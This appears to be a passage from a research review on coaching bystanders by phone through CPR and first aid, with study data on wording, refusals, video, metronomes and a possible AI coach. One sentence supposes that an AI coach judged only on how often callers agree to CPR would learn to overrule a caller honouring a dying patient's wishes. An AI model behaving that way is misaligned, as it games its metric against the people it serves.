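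Stressed callers started after a median of 164 seconds, compared with 146 for other callers, though the difference could be due to chance. Dispatchers had begun instructing the stressed callers slightly earlier, at 112 seconds compared with 119. If the delay is real, it arose between hearing the instructions and acting on them, where better wording could help.

The comparison has limits. A third of the calmer callers were health professionals, and dispatchers encouraged the stressed callers more, which may have offset some of the effects of panic. Tuffley and colleagues also left out arrests that the dispatcher never recognised, where panic may do more harm. Still, the results give a coach little reason to spend time calming the caller before giving the first instruction. Several Australian call-takers thought the work itself steadied people by giving them something to do.

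Four of the UK call-handlers said children were the easiest callers to instruct. One recalled callers as young as seven, who simply answered the questions and followed the instructions.

### "We're going to do CPR"

The best evidence on how to get callers to start comes from Riou, Ball and colleagues (2018), in *'We're going to do CPR'*. They grouped 424 Australian emergency calls by the words the dispatcher first used to bring up CPR.

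| How the dispatcher raised CPR | Example | Callers who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| As something about to happen | "We are going to do CPR" | 97% |
| As an obligation | "We need to do CPR" | 84% |
| As a question of willingness | "Do you want to do CPR?" | 43% |

A question about willingness invites a "no" and asks a frightened person to make a decision that the dispatcher has already made, which could explain the reluctance. But the dispatchers chose their own words instead of being randomly assigned them, so they may have asked "do you want to" mainly in response to callers who already sounded frail or doubtful.

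Suppose the wording has no effect, and dispatchers only choose it by how reluctant the caller sounds. Suppose also that willing callers always agree and unwilling callers agree 38% of the time, which is how often dispatchers in the study persuaded callers who had first refused. By a rough calculation, producing the figures in the table would require 92% of the callers who heard "do you want to" to be unwilling, but only 5% of those who heard "we are going to". Dispatchers can hear reluctance, but surely not that well. The wording probably explains some of the gap, though a trial might find a much smaller effect.

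The study also measured whether callers agreed to do CPR, which doesn't show whether they did compressions well or whether the patient survived. It included only patients whom paramedics then tried to resuscitate, which leaves out many people for whom CPR was pointless or unwanted. The 97% therefore comes from cases in which the caller was usually right to agree.

Other evidence supports this but is not conclusive. Arizona switched from asking to telling, but that was only one of several changes. A dispatch centre in Taiwan trained its staff in persuasion techniques from marketing, such as getting a small commitment first. Staff then recognised cardiac arrest sooner and callers started compressions sooner, but the rise in the share of patients receiving telephone CPR was not statistically significant.

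### Answering a refusal

Callers who first decline to give CPR often agree later. In the 2018 study, callers initially declined in 66 calls, and dispatchers won agreement in 25 of them by raising CPR several times.

What the call-taker says to a reluctant caller seems to matter. In *Caller resistance to perform cardio-pulmonary resuscitation in emergency calls for cardiac arrest*, Riou, Ball and colleagues (2020) studied 65 calls in which the caller resisted at first. Some callers said they could not do it. Others gave an opinion about the patient, typically that it was too late. With the second group, explaining the purpose of CPR ("this is to help him in the meantime") seemed to work, but saying "it's up to you" did not.

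*Breaking down barriers* (Aldridge, Perera and colleagues, 2025) examined 31 calls in which the caller thought CPR inappropriate, either because the patient seemed dead or because he seemed alive. Callers overcame 71% of the barriers to starting and 88% of the barriers to carrying on. Call-takers usually combined the caller's name or a word of encouragement with a direct instruction and either a reason or the news that the ambulance was coming. Because they rarely used one technique alone, the study cannot show which techniques were effective.

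An AI can copy most of this. "The ambulance is on its way" is persuasive because it is normally true when a dispatcher says it, but an AI coach on the caller's own phone must confirm that someone has sent an ambulance before saying so.

### When to press and when to accept a refusal

Wording that more than doubles agreement deserves some suspicion. "We're going to do CPR" assumes consent the caller has not given, and it works partly by making it awkward to refuse.

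A reason to use the phrase anyway is that the patient cannot speak and has only minutes. The caller is deciding for the patient while too frightened to weigh the decision well. The phrase hides no facts from her, and she can still say no. Giving her a reason is even easier to defend, because it will still seem sound to her when she thinks about it the next day. Sales techniques are harder to defend by that test, and a false promise fails it.

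The action threshold for starting CPR was based only on survival, so the argument holds only if the patient would want to survive this way. For someone who has refused CPR in advance, a successful resuscitation is not a benefit, and firm wording makes the bystander more likely to override the refusal.

Under UK professional guidance, "there should be an initial presumption in favour of CPR" where nobody has recorded a decision (quoted in *Family members, ambulance clinicians and attempting CPR in the community*, *Journal of Medical Ethics*, 2021). Ambulance clinicians may decide against CPR where it would be futile, for instance when someone in the last stage of a terminal illness is dying as expected. The article criticises the guidance for not telling clinicians to listen to what the family says the patient would have wanted.

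Unlike a clinician in the room, UK call-handlers cannot see a do-not-resuscitate order, so they leave it to the ambulance crew to act on it. They describe unclear orders as a frequent cause of delay. Such orders came up in only 9 of the 655 Copenhagen calls. Asking every caller about one would delay help for many patients to identify the few who have an order, but a coach should listen for any mention. Asking may justify the delay in a care home, where one UK call-handler said most residents have an order.

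The reason for the refusal should decide how hard the coach presses:

- If the caller is afraid, does not know how, or thinks it is too late, the coach should give a reason and try again, more than once.
- If the caller cannot do it, the coach should change the task. She can call a neighbour, push where the patient lies, or take turns with someone else. A caller with a heart condition may be able to manage a few minutes, but the choice is hers.
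- If the caller says that the patient has refused CPR or was expected to die, the coach should ask one short question to confirm it, such as "Is there a signed form?" If a dispatcher is on the line, the decision should go to the dispatcher. Otherwise a clear yes should end the pressing.

The hard cases fall between these. A relative who says "I think her time is up" may be guessing about an old woman who would have wanted every chance, or may be repeating what she said last week. One Australian call-taker described a man who declined CPR for a woman in her nineties with serious lung disease. The call-taker guessed that he wanted her to die peacefully rather than be dragged onto the floor, and thought that was "kind of nice". No script could have settled that case, and a coach judged only on how often callers agree to give CPR would learn to overrule him.

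Call-takers in the same study also said that CPR helps the caller, who can later feel that they did everything possible. They may well be right, though the researchers did not interview callers. This benefit is a good reason to support someone who is already trying, but it does not justify putting a dying patient through CPR that she did not want.

After accepting a refusal, a coach should stay on the line, make sure that help is still coming, and tell the caller that she can change her mind.

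### Callers who do not share the coach's language

In an Australian study that Imbriaco and colleagues include, 14.2% of callers had limited command of the call-taker's language. A language barrier delayed getting the address by 15 seconds, recognising the arrest by 18 and starting CPR by 44. If the Singapore figure applied here, a 44-second delay would lower the odds of survival by about 30%. The hardest parts were getting the address and positioning the patient. UK call-handlers also say that "breathing" and "bleeding" are easy to confuse over the phone.

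An interpreter can join the call, but connecting one may take longer than the patient has. Los Angeles instead simplified its questions with a new dispatch system that asked fewer of them, skipped those the caller had already answered, and told callers early that help was coming. Sanko, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of Emergency Medical Dispatch Systems for Performance of Telecommunicator-Assisted Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, examined 597 calls and found that after the change, when callers had limited English, more patients received telephone CPR, and they received it sooner. The study cannot rule out the effect of other changes over the same period, but asking short questions takes little effort and probably helps everyone.

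An AI has a plausible advantage here because it could speak the caller's language from the first sentence. Imbriaco and colleagues mention this possibility but want it tested in real cardiac arrests, with noise and several people talking. A system that mishears an accent would bring back the delay that a language barrier causes.

### One action at a time

A willing caller can still lose track of the instructions. An Australian call-taker complained that the standard protocol delivers "heaps of instructions straight out" to people who are probably not listening. Another call-taker reads the whole passage as required, then repeats it step by step.

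Tippayanate, Phonkanya and colleagues tested a simpler script in Thailand in *Reducing cognitive load in dispatcher-assisted CPR* (2026). They randomly assigned 42 university students with no CPR training to two equal groups. One group heard the national script, which has 21 steps. The other heard 16 short commands of one action each, with a little encouragement and no explanations. Each student handled one simulated call, using a manikin that recorded the compressions.

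| Result | 21-step script | 16-step script |
|---|---|---|
| Arrest recognised within 60 seconds | 47.6% | 90.5% |
| Median time to recognition | 74 s | 52 s |
| Median mental effort (1 to 9) | 6 | 4 |
| Median time to first compression | 260 s | 188 s |
| Students pushing at 100 to 120 a minute | 2 of 21 | 1 of 21 |
| Students reaching 5 cm depth | 0 of 21 | 0 of 21 |

The shorter script was easier to follow, and students recognised the arrest sooner. It also left out checking the address, a step a real service cannot skip, so part of the time it saved did not come from its wording. Compressions started 72 seconds sooner with the shorter script, but the difference was not statistically significant in so small a trial.

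The last row shows that none of the 42 students pushed deep enough and nearly all pushed too slowly, even though they were young, in a calm room, and coached by a trained dispatcher. Many knelt too close or put their hands too low on the chest, and most stopped pushing whenever the dispatcher paused. The better script got them to start compressions sooner but did not improve their technique.

### Which changes to the wording help

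Other manikin trials have changed one part of the instructions at a time. Chen, Ko and colleagues (2019) reviewed 42 studies in *Interventions to improve the quality of bystander cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, and the table shows five of their most useful comparisons. In each pair of numbers, the result with the change comes first.

| Change to telephone instructions | People | Time to first compression | Mean depth | Other result |
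|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Push as hard as you can" instead of "push down firmly 2 inches" | 332 | – | 36.4 vs 29.7 mm | Correct depth: 32% vs 1% of compressions |
| Simplified compression-only script | 117 | 61 vs 79 s | 35.6 vs 29.7 mm | Correct hand position: 35% vs 84% |
| Adding "put the phone down" | 215 | 65 vs 65 s | 32.8 vs 33.6 mm | No clear difference |
| Leaving out breaths (UK, 2003) | 59 | 184 vs 245 s | – | Compressions given: 461 vs 186 |
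| Leaving out breaths (US, 2006) | 50 | 72 vs 117 s | – | Time without compressions: 13% vs 36% |

The instruction "Push as hard as you can" is the clearest success. A person kneeling over a chest can't measure two inches but knows what pushing hard feels like. Even so, the average depth stayed well short of today's 5 cm standard, and the 32% met a shallower one.

Callers given the simplified script started 18 seconds sooner and pushed deeper, but far fewer had their hands in the right place. In the British trial, too, hands were less often in the right place when the script left out the breaths (14% against 38%). Anyone who shortens a script has to check whether the cuts make other parts of the technique worse.

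A longer question can save time if it tells the helper what to do with her hands. *Potential to enhance telephone cardiopulmonary resuscitation with improved instructions* (Hölzing, Brinkrolf and colleagues, 2023) used 41 simulated calls in Germany to compare two ways of asking about breathing. With "Is he breathing normally?", 64.3% of the helpers checked. With "When you tilt the head backward, does the chest rise and fall?", 92.6% did, and the first compression came after 80 seconds instead of 95.

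The German result is weaker than it looks because the researchers did not randomise the wording. They used the first wording in the early simulations and the second in the later ones, and the same physician gave all the instructions, so practice may explain some of the gain. The manikin also could not gasp. If a real patient gasped, asking whether the chest moves could draw the same false "yes" that misled the dispatcher who took the Copenhagen son-in-law's call. The lesson about concrete actions applies better to other steps than to checking for breathing.

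The helpers in that study pushed 47 to 53 mm deep on average, so telephone coaching does not inevitably lead to the Thai result. These helpers were volunteers who knew they would be resuscitating someone, and two thirds were men.

Leaving the patient's clothes on would remove another step. Chest compressions can be done through clothing, so undressing can wait until there is an AED to attach. Of the German helpers, 40 of 41 removed the clothing when instructed to, but the study had no group that left it on, so it is unclear how much time this would save.

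An AI should let a caller who already knows CPR begin compressions without waiting for the script, and coach them while they push. In an American study from 1989, trained volunteers without telephone instructions began compressions after about 75 seconds, while those who followed instructions took nearly four minutes. The instructed group pushed deeper, at 18 mm compared with 12 mm, but both depths were far too shallow by today's standard.

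### Compressions alone for adults, breaths for children

Leaving out breaths appeals to dispatch centres because, in the manikin trials, callers started up to a minute sooner and spent more of the time pushing. But they also tired sooner. In a Japanese manikin trial with 213 people, those giving compressions alone were already pushing less well after about a minute than those who also gave breaths.

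For adults, Del Rios and colleagues give compression-only instructions a strong recommendation and, since 2025, the highest grade of evidence, citing a meta-analysis of randomised trials. ILCOR rates the evidence for the same advice as low-certainty. Its rating reflects how much doubt the results leave, while the American grade from Del Rios and colleagues mainly reflects the type of study.

Children's hearts stop after a breathing problem more often than adults' do, when the blood is already short of oxygen. In large observational studies, children did best with compressions and breaths, and better with compressions alone than with no CPR. Del Rios and colleagues therefore stress breaths for children up to puberty, but they list as an open question whether telephone instructions should include breaths for children or for arrests with particular causes, such as an opioid overdose.

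A Japanese study of children supports a compromise in which the dispatcher coaches breaths if the caller has training and is willing to give them, and compressions alone otherwise. A coach should therefore find out early whether the patient is a child and, if so, ask whether the caller knows how to give breaths.

### From a written answer to a spoken script

Someone who types a question about a collapsed man might get an answer like this one, which is invented but typical:

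> Call emergency services immediately. Place the person on their back on a firm, flat surface and kneel beside them. Put the heel of one hand on the centre of the chest, place your other hand on top and interlock your fingers. Keep your elbows straight and push down at least 5 cm (2 inches), 100–120 times a minute, letting the chest rise back fully after each push. If you are trained, give 2 rescue breaths after every 30 pushes. Use an AED as soon as one is available. Continue until help arrives.

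The answer is accurate, but it takes about 40 seconds to read aloud and contains a dozen instructions, most of which the listener will have forgotten by the end. The table shows it rewritten as spoken instructions for a woman who is alone with an adult man, has answered no to both opening questions, and has an ambulance on the way.

| Written answer | Spoken instruction | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
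| Call emergency services | "The ambulance is on its way. Put me on speaker." | She has already called. The news encourages her, and the speaker frees both hands. |
| On their back on a firm, flat surface | "Roll him onto his back. Tell me when he's flat." | This step fails most often, so the coach waits for an answer. |
| Kneel beside them | "Kneel by his chest." | "Beside" could mean his legs. |
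| Heel of one hand on the centre of the chest | "Put the bottom of your palm on the middle of his chest." | "Heel of the hand" may confuse her. With "middle of the chest", about nine in ten German helpers found the right place. |
| Other hand on top, fingers interlocked | "Put your other hand on top." | She can start without interlocking her fingers. |
| Elbows straight | "Keep your arms straight." | It is a separate action, so it gets its own sentence. |
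| Push down at least 5 cm | "We're going to push now. Push as hard as you can." | The first sentence assumes agreement. The second asks for effort, which she can judge, and not for a distance. |
| 100–120 compressions per minute | "Push every time I count. One, two, three, four." | She cannot work out a rate, but she can follow a beat. |
| Allow the chest to recoil fully | Once she is pushing: "Let his chest come right back up." | She does not need this in order to start. |
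| 2 breaths after every 30 compressions | Nothing | He is an adult. |
| Use an AED | Nothing, unless a second person arrives | She would have to stop pushing to fetch one. |
| Continue until help arrives | "Keep going. I'm staying with you." | The Thai students stopped when the voice did. |

The spoken and written versions both take about 50 words to reach the first push. But in the spoken one, the coach leaves time for each action before giving the next, so she has done all the earlier steps by the time she hears the instruction to push. The coach asks her to report back only once before the pushing starts, because confirming every step would use up the seconds that the short sentences save. Someone grading against a checklist of guideline items would still prefer the written answer, because it mentions the compression depth, the rescue breaths and the AED.

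Encouragement needs as much care as the instructions. The Thai script included "You can save this life—start now!", which is rousing but promises a lot when about nine in ten patients die. The caller may remember the words for years, and "You're giving him a chance" is true whether or not he survives.

The script also needs replies for when she does not follow it. If she says he is too heavy, the coach can tell her to bend his far knee and pull it towards her. If she says he is gone, the coach can answer, "This is to help him until they get there. Put your hands on his chest." If the patient turns out to be her eight-year-old son, the coach should ask whether she knows how to give breaths and, if she does not, start her on compressions.

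## Checking and correcting the helper during the task

Once the caller starts chest compressions, the coach has to check whether the caller is doing them correctly. None of the 42 students in the Thai simulation pushed deep enough.

The coach watches or listens, compares what the helper is doing with the target, gives one correction, then observes again and repeats the cycle. A helper who hears three corrections at once has to choose between them, so the coach should start with the fault that harms the patient most. During chest compressions, if the helper has stopped, restarting comes first. Hand position comes next, before depth, pace and letting the chest rise, because hands in the wrong place spoil every later push.

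*A Closed-Loop CPR Training Glove with Integrated Tactile Sensing and Haptic Feedback* (2026) notes that the recommended pace is one compression every 500 to 600 milliseconds. A three-second sentence therefore lasts five or six compressions. After saying "faster", the coach should wait several compressions before judging the result. If it repeats the word before the helper has had time to respond, the helper may speed up well past the target.

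### What the coach can hear, see or measure

| Channel | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Helper counting aloud | Pace, pauses, breathlessness | Depth and hand position |
| Background sound | Other people in the room, an AED's spoken prompts | Most faults in technique |
| Live video | Hand position, pace, posture, tiredness | Depth, for the most part |
| Phone camera on the floor, read by software | Pace and pauses | Depth |
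| Motion sensor in a watch, with or without a chest camera | Pace, and an estimate of depth | Anything at all, if the helper has no such device |

Counting aloud is the easiest of these, but the coach shouldn't also ask helpers to describe what they're doing. For *EgoEMS*, Weerasinghe, Ge and colleagues (2025) recorded ambulance staff and members of the public in simulated emergencies. The members of the public struggled to describe their actions during CPR, so the researchers told them to do it without describing it.

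A metronome helps people keep the right pace, but it doesn't show the coach how well they are doing compressions. Dainty, Debaty and colleagues (2024), in *Interventions to optimize dispatcher-assisted CPR instructions*, reviewed 31 studies for ILCOR. In one manikin trial with 64 people, 97% of those who heard a metronome kept to the right pace, compared with 15% of those who did not. However, a median of 69% of compressions in the metronome group were shallower than 38 mm, compared with 16% in the other group. Some helpers may have kept up with the beat by pushing less hard, so a coach that uses a metronome should keep telling the helper to push hard. Encouragement alone may not be enough, since in another trial it improved the pace but not the depth.

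The speed of the beat may matter too. In a third trial, all 24 people who followed a beat of 110 a minute stayed between 100 and 120, but only 7 of the 27 who followed a beat of 100 did, and that group averaged 128. Dainty and colleagues describe this trial inconsistently, so it is only weak evidence. Another reason to use 110 is that it is in the middle of the range, which leaves equal room for error on either side.

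In a Russian manikin trial with 109 people, those who followed a recording did CPR about as well as those coached by a live dispatcher, and they started five seconds sooner. This may be because a dispatcher who can only hear the helper learns too little to correct much. If so, an AI could do as well as the dispatcher by reading out a good script at the right pace. The trial did not test things a recording cannot do, such as answering a refusal or reacting when the patient speaks.

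### Audio against video coaching

Video lets the coach see more mistakes to correct. Dainty and colleagues include a study of 52 real emergency calls in Copenhagen, in which dispatchers watched the helpers on video and corrected their CPR. Researchers judged the CPR by eye before and after the corrections.

| Judged correct | Before video guidance | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hand position | 55.6% | 72.2% |
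| Pace | 50.0% | 74.4% |
| Depth | 21.1% | 30.0% |
| Full release of the chest | 63.3% | 61.1% |

The study had no comparison group, and some helpers might have improved with practice alone. Still, the largest gains were in the things a camera shows best.

Randomised simulations show a similar pattern. *Outcomes of audio-instructed and video-instructed dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation* (Bielski, Böttiger and colleagues, 2022) pooled eight of them. In the trials that reported pace, 55% of helpers pushed at an adequate pace with video and 29% with audio. Average depth was 42 mm with video and 39 mm with audio. Both are too shallow, and the difference could be due to chance. A later analysis of 15 trials with 1,556 people, *Video-Assisted Versus Audio-Assisted Dispatcher Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation for Optimizing Compression Quality* (2025), also found a better pace with video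 but no clear gain in depth.

For hand position, video can make up for much of a helper's lack of training. In a Belgian trial of CPR for children, 23% of untrained volunteers placed their hands adequately with telephone coaching, and 60% did with video coaching. Among trained volunteers coached by telephone, 77% did.

Video coaching can delay the start of chest compressions. In a Taiwanese trial, helpers coached by video gave the first compression after 145 seconds, compared with 116 seconds for those coached by audio. Seoul's dispatchers avoid most of this delay by coaching the first cycle of CPR by voice and only then asking another person at the scene to switch to video.

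The most striking patient results also come from Seoul. Lee, You and colleagues (2021), in *The effect of video-instructed versus audio-instructed dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, studied 2,109 adults whose collapse a bystander witnessed in 2018 or 2019. Patients in the video group had far better outcomes, but they also had better chances from the outset.

| | Video (387 patients) | Audio (1,722 patients) |
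|---|---|---|
| Favourable neurological outcome | 19.4% | 6.8% |
| Survival to hospital discharge | 27.1% | 12.3% |
| Mean age | 64.9 | 72.2 |
| Arrest away from home and from medical or nursing institutions | 32.6% | 17.4% |
| Shockable heart rhythm when paramedics arrived | 39.5% | 20.8% |

After adjustment for age, sex, illnesses, location and the delay before CPR, the odds ratio for a favourable neurological outcome was 2.11 (1.48 to 3.01). The adjustment left out heart rhythm, although the paper cites figures in which 21.3% of patients with a shockable rhythm did well, compared with 2.7% and 0.6% for the two other types. At those rates, 9.3% of the video group and 5.5% of the audio group in Seoul would have done well even if video had no effect, a difference equal to about 30% of the observed gap.

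Lee, You and colleagues also looked at patients with a shockable rhythm separately, and video was still associated with better outcomes (odds ratio 1.94). But dispatchers often could not set up video if the caller was alone or too confused to work the phone. This could make video look more helpful than it was, because a calm caller and a second person who can take over compressions help the patient with or without a camera. Separating patients by rhythm could have the opposite effect and hide part of a real benefit, if good CPR helps keep a heart in a shockable rhythm until the paramedics arrive.

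An earlier Seoul study, of 1,720 patients in 2017, found no clear effect after adjustment (odds ratio 1.28, interval 0.73 to 2.26). Lee, You and colleagues suggest that the study's first three months, a trial period, lowered its results, and that dispatchers later did better because they sent a picture of the correct position to the caller's screen. This is plausible, but the two studies' intervals overlap so much that their results may not conflict.

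Bielski and colleagues conclude that video increases survival, but their patient data come only from these two Seoul cohorts, and they pooled the raw figures without the original researchers' adjustments. A nationwide registry study, *Video-vs audio-instructed dispatcher-assisted CPR and outcomes* (2026), adds more patients, but callers were not randomly assigned to video or audio.

Syfrah, a website that carries trial registrations, lists a trial that assigns clusters of calls either to audio coaching alone or to audio followed by video, if the phone and connection can support video and a second bystander is present. A Danish trial on the same site, which Syfrah links to a July 2025 paper in *JAMA Network Open*, randomised dispatchers' calls to video or telephone. It had 20,539 participants, according to Veeva's *dispatch of emergency call using video streaming compared with traditional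 telephone communication*, but it covered emergency calls in general, so it provides little evidence about coaching compressions.

Ambulance services have started using video without waiting for such trials. In September 2025 the East of England Ambulance Service became the first in the UK to use live video during cardiac arrests, with advanced paramedics at a dedicated desk, according to the Association of Ambulance Chief Executives' *Improving CPR through the UK's first use of live video*. The evidence so far supports using video to correct hand position and compression rate. It is not yet known whether video saves lives, and a coach should never delay the first compression to set it up.

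### Saying too much, and falling silent

Talking to someone who is doing CPR can interrupt the compressions. In *Drone delivery of an automated external defibrillator* (Sanfridsson, Sparrevik and colleagues, 2019), eight Swedish volunteers aged 73 to 80 did CPR on a manikin, following a dispatcher's instructions, until a drone brought an AED. None had trained in CPR in the previous 20 years. When the dispatcher gave long instructions about the drone, participants stopped compressions to listen. Short phrases such as "you're doing a good job" helped their compressions. Eight people are too few to show how common these responses are, but the participants were close in age to many real helpers, since most Swedish cardiac arrests happen at home and the median patient is 71.

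Going quiet is the opposite mistake. The Thai students tended to stop pushing whenever the dispatcher paused, perhaps because they thought something else was coming.

If the phone plays a continuous click or count, the helper always has a beat to push to, and the coach can listen or think without leaving her in silence. Corrections need to be short enough to fit over the beat, such as "Harder. Harder. That's it." Longer instructions, such as how to attach an AED's pads, should go to a second person if there is one.

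Research on CPR training gives another reason to leave the beat on. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Scaffolding to Internalization*, observed eight novices and interviewed them and six instructors. One novice said that an interruption was enough to lose the rhythm for good. Instructors said that once the metronome stopped, learners' pace drifted and their compressions returned to whatever depth felt comfortable. A coach in a real emergency doesn't have to withdraw this support, as a teacher eventually must, because the helper doesn't need to learn to manage without it.

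The same novices kept glancing at the screen that showed their results, and one instructor said that compressions got worse the more they looked away. This is a reason not to put live feedback on the helper's phone screen. A picture may still help before she starts. Dainty and colleagues reviewed a trial of 85 people in which those who followed an animation on a mobile phone placed their hands more accurately than those who followed a dispatcher's voice.

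### Tired helpers and extra hands

Chest compressions get weaker as the helper tires, within about a minute in some manikin studies. On an audio call, the coach can judge her fatigue only from her breathing and counting. On video, a dispatcher can see that she is tiring and pick out someone to replace her.

Lee, You and colleagues suspect this is part of how video helps. They found a benefit among patients who had waited at least eight minutes for CPR, but no significant benefit among those who had waited less. The result is weak evidence about fatigue, because the wait before CPR does not measure how long anyone pushed.

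Some helpers are too light to push the chest down far enough, and the coach could mistake this for tiredness or timidity. Pushing an adult man's chest down 5 to 6 cm typically takes 500 to 600 newtons, according to *A Closed-Loop CPR Training Glove with Integrated Tactile Sensing and Haptic Feedback*, and 500 newtons is the weight of a person of about 51 kg. The glove's developers lowered the target for lighter participants, who had trouble reaching it, but a real chest needs the same force whoever is pushing. If a small helper is already pushing as hard as she can, telling her to push harder won't help. The coach should tell her to straighten her arms and bring her shoulders over her hands, or find someone heavier.

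Rescuers usually swap about every two minutes. The coach can keep the pause in compressions short by having the next person kneel across the patient before the first one stops: "Keep pushing. Tom, kneel opposite her. When I say switch, you take over." Names matter because an instruction addressed to the whole room may get no response.

Xu, Qu and colleagues, in *Tele-Instruction Tool for Multiple Lay Responders Providing Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, tested a script for directing three people at once. The dispatcher first asks whether the caller can find others to help, then assigns roles. The researchers randomly assigned 44 teams to follow a dispatcher using the script or to manage without a dispatcher. All the participants had just learned single-rescuer CPR, and most were young, so an untrained family may not do as well. The table gives medians or shares from the first test, before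 any team training.

| Result | No dispatcher | Dispatcher with team script |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first compression | 20 s | 25 s |
| Time to first shock | 77 s | 105.5 s |
| Compressions per minute | 104.5 | 112 |
| Depth | 4.7 cm | 5.3 cm |
| Team stood clear during the shock | 8.7% | 40% |

The difference in depth could be due to chance, and both groups pushed at an acceptable pace. The script's clearest benefit was safety during the shock, and its clearest drawback was the time it took. Because the dispatcher could not see how well the teams were doing, the study tested assigning jobs but not correcting technique. For people who already know CPR, the results favour letting them start and assigning roles while someone is pushing.

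In the drone simulation, participants who were alone left the patient for a median of 94 seconds to fetch the AED from 50 metres away. When there were two people, one continued compressions while the other went, so there was no interruption. Nobody hesitated when the dispatcher told them to go. A helper who trusts the coach this much will not weigh the gap in compressions against the value of the shock, so the coach has to make that judgement.

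### What an AI needs for this loop

An AI coach's corrections can arrive slightly late, because a helper who is pushing too gently now will almost certainly still be doing so in two seconds. The beat she pushes to is more sensitive to delay, but only if the delay varies. She still hears a regular beat if every click arrives half a second late, but if the delay varies between 0 and 200 milliseconds, the gaps between clicks can be off by more than a third. The phone should therefore generate the beat itself instead of receiving it over the network. Delay is most serious when the situation changes, for instance when the helper stops or says the patient is moving.

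Interruptions are harder to handle in an emergency than in ordinary conversation. *Reality Copilot* (Yu, Zhang and Yu, 2026) describes a hands-free headset assistant that uses software to detect when the user is speaking. A system that treated all speech as the user's turn would be interrupted every time the helper counted "one, two, three, four", and by crying, relatives and the AED's own voice. The AI has to keep talking while the helper counts, but stop at once if the helper says "he's opened his eyes". It should also go quiet when the AED speaks, because the helper needs to hear the instruction to stand clear.

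Noise slows down checking and correcting the helper. *Video livestreaming from medical emergency callers' smartphones to emergency medical dispatch centres* describes a Norwegian simulation with 90 volunteer bystanders in which heavy background noise made dispatchers repeat more instructions. Picture quality was also worse at night.

An AI coach must also speak without being asked. *Reality Copilot* responds when the user speaks, which suits a student soldering a circuit, but a helper who has stopped pushing from exhaustion may say nothing. Yu and colleagues demonstrate their prototype with three everyday uses and report neither its delays nor any test with users. Their work is evidence that such a system can be built, but it doesn't show whether the system could coach someone through an emergency.

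The AI can see the helper's hands only if the camera is in the right place, and a lone helper has nobody to hold it. Bánfai, Betlehem and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility of video-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation when the lay responder is alone*, asked ten university employees, two of them CPR teachers, to prop up a phone so that a dispatcher could watch them. All ten managed it, usually by leaning the phone against a table leg indoors or a shoe or stone outdoors. This took an average of 23 seconds in a living room and 34 in a yard. At the rate in the Singapore study, those delays would lower the odds of survival by about 17% and 24%. Not all of that time is extra, because the helper has to put the phone down anyway, but the participants were calm and real callers would probably be slower.

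Five CPR instructors then watched the recordings. They judged hand position correctly in 86% of viewings and pace in 84%, but depth in only 32%. If the choices for depth were "too shallow", "right" and "too deep", 32% is no better than random guessing.

Depth is also what most helpers get wrong. In the simulations that Bielski and colleagues pooled, only 22% of helpers with audio coaching reached an adequate depth, and the average suggests that most of the others were too shallow. A coach that told everyone to push harder would therefore be right more often than the instructors who watched. An AI that cannot measure depth reliably should tell everyone to push harder and use its camera to check hands and pace.

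Software has been able to measure the pace of chest compressions from a phone for years. *Chest compression rate measurement from smartphone video* describes a method in which the phone lies on the floor beside the patient and software detects the rhythm of the helper's movement, even if only a shoulder is in view. *Real-Time Chest Compression Quality Measurements by Smartphone Camera* (Meinich-Bache, Engan and colleagues, 2018) presents an app that updates the pace every half second for both caller and dispatcher. Leaving the phone on the floor may work best for a lone helper, because she does not have to aim the camera.

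Newer systems estimate depth as well, but with more equipment. Weerasinghe and colleagues combined a chest-mounted camera with a motion sensor in a smartwatch and checked the estimates against a sensor in the manikin. Their system analyzed five seconds of data at a time. Its F1 score was 0.83 for feedback on depth and 0.52 for feedback on pace, where 1 means no missed faults and no false ones. The short window may explain the poor score for pace, because one compression more or less in five seconds changes the rate by 12 a minute, and the target range is only 20 wide.

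Those scores combine the 46 ambulance professionals with the 16 members of the public, even though the public's pace varied much more than the professionals' did. A system that learned mainly from professionals' steady movements could misread untrained helpers, who most need correcting, so developers should report results for them separately.

Weerasinghe and colleagues also tested Qwen-2.5, a general-purpose AI model, without training it for the task. It correctly named the step a responder was carrying out 38% of the time, compared with 62% for the best model trained on the recordings. Current models may do far better, but even a high score would not show that a model can tell whether a frightened bystander's hands are too low on the patient's chest, because most of the 67 steps were professional procedures such as checking blood pressure.

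## Lay care guided at a distance beyond CPR

CPR is easier to coach than most first aid in that nearly every patient who needs it needs the same movement, and an unneeded attempt rarely does serious harm. With a bleeding leg, a birth or swallowed pills, the coach has to work out what the patient needs, then judge whether the person on the phone can do it.

Dispatchers often miss what an injured patient needs. Bakke, Steinvik and colleagues (2017), in *Effect and accuracy of emergency dispatch telephone guidance to bystanders in trauma*, compared 311 recorded calls in northern Norway with what the ambulance crews found on arrival. Dispatchers had advised only 35% of the measures the crews thought necessary. They recommended opening the airway for 16 of the 26 patients who needed it, but the recovery position for only 7 of the 23 who needed that.

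If the dispatchers had read out every measure their reference guide suggested, they would have covered 94% of patients' needs, but also recommended 92% of the measures that patients did not need.

Callers who received guidance did not give better first aid than those who didn't. Most people in the region helped without prompting, so there was little for guidance to improve. All 20 guided callers attempted potentially life-saving measures, compared with 18 of 22 unguided callers, a difference that could be due to chance.

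Video may help the coach recognise when first aid is needed. Idland, Kramer-Johansen and colleagues studied 113 Norwegian cases in *Can video streaming improve first aid for injured patients?* (2024). The odds that the dispatcher recognised a need for first aid were about five times higher with video (odds ratio 5.30, 1.11 to 25.44), but the first aid was not clearly better. Dispatchers chose when to use video, and did so in only 12 cases.

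### Stopping severe bleeding

Direct pressure controls most bleeding from wounds, according to Brigham and Women's Hospital. When it fails on an arm or leg, the helper may need a tourniquet, a strap tightened around the limb until no blood gets past, usually by twisting a rod. A loose tourniquet can speed up the bleeding, because it may block the veins that carry blood out of the limb while the arteries keep pumping blood in. People at the scene of the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing improvised 27 tourniquets, and later research found that they had applied all of them incorrectly.

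In *Effectiveness of instructional interventions for hemorrhage control readiness for laypersons* (2018), Goralnick, Chaudhary and colleagues tested whether instructions at the scene could prevent such mistakes. They randomly assigned 465 lay people at a Massachusetts sports stadium to four groups, then asked each person to apply a tourniquet in a simulated emergency.

| Help | People | Correct tourniquets |
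|---|---|---|
| None | 104 | 16% |
| Flashcards | 117 | 19.6% |
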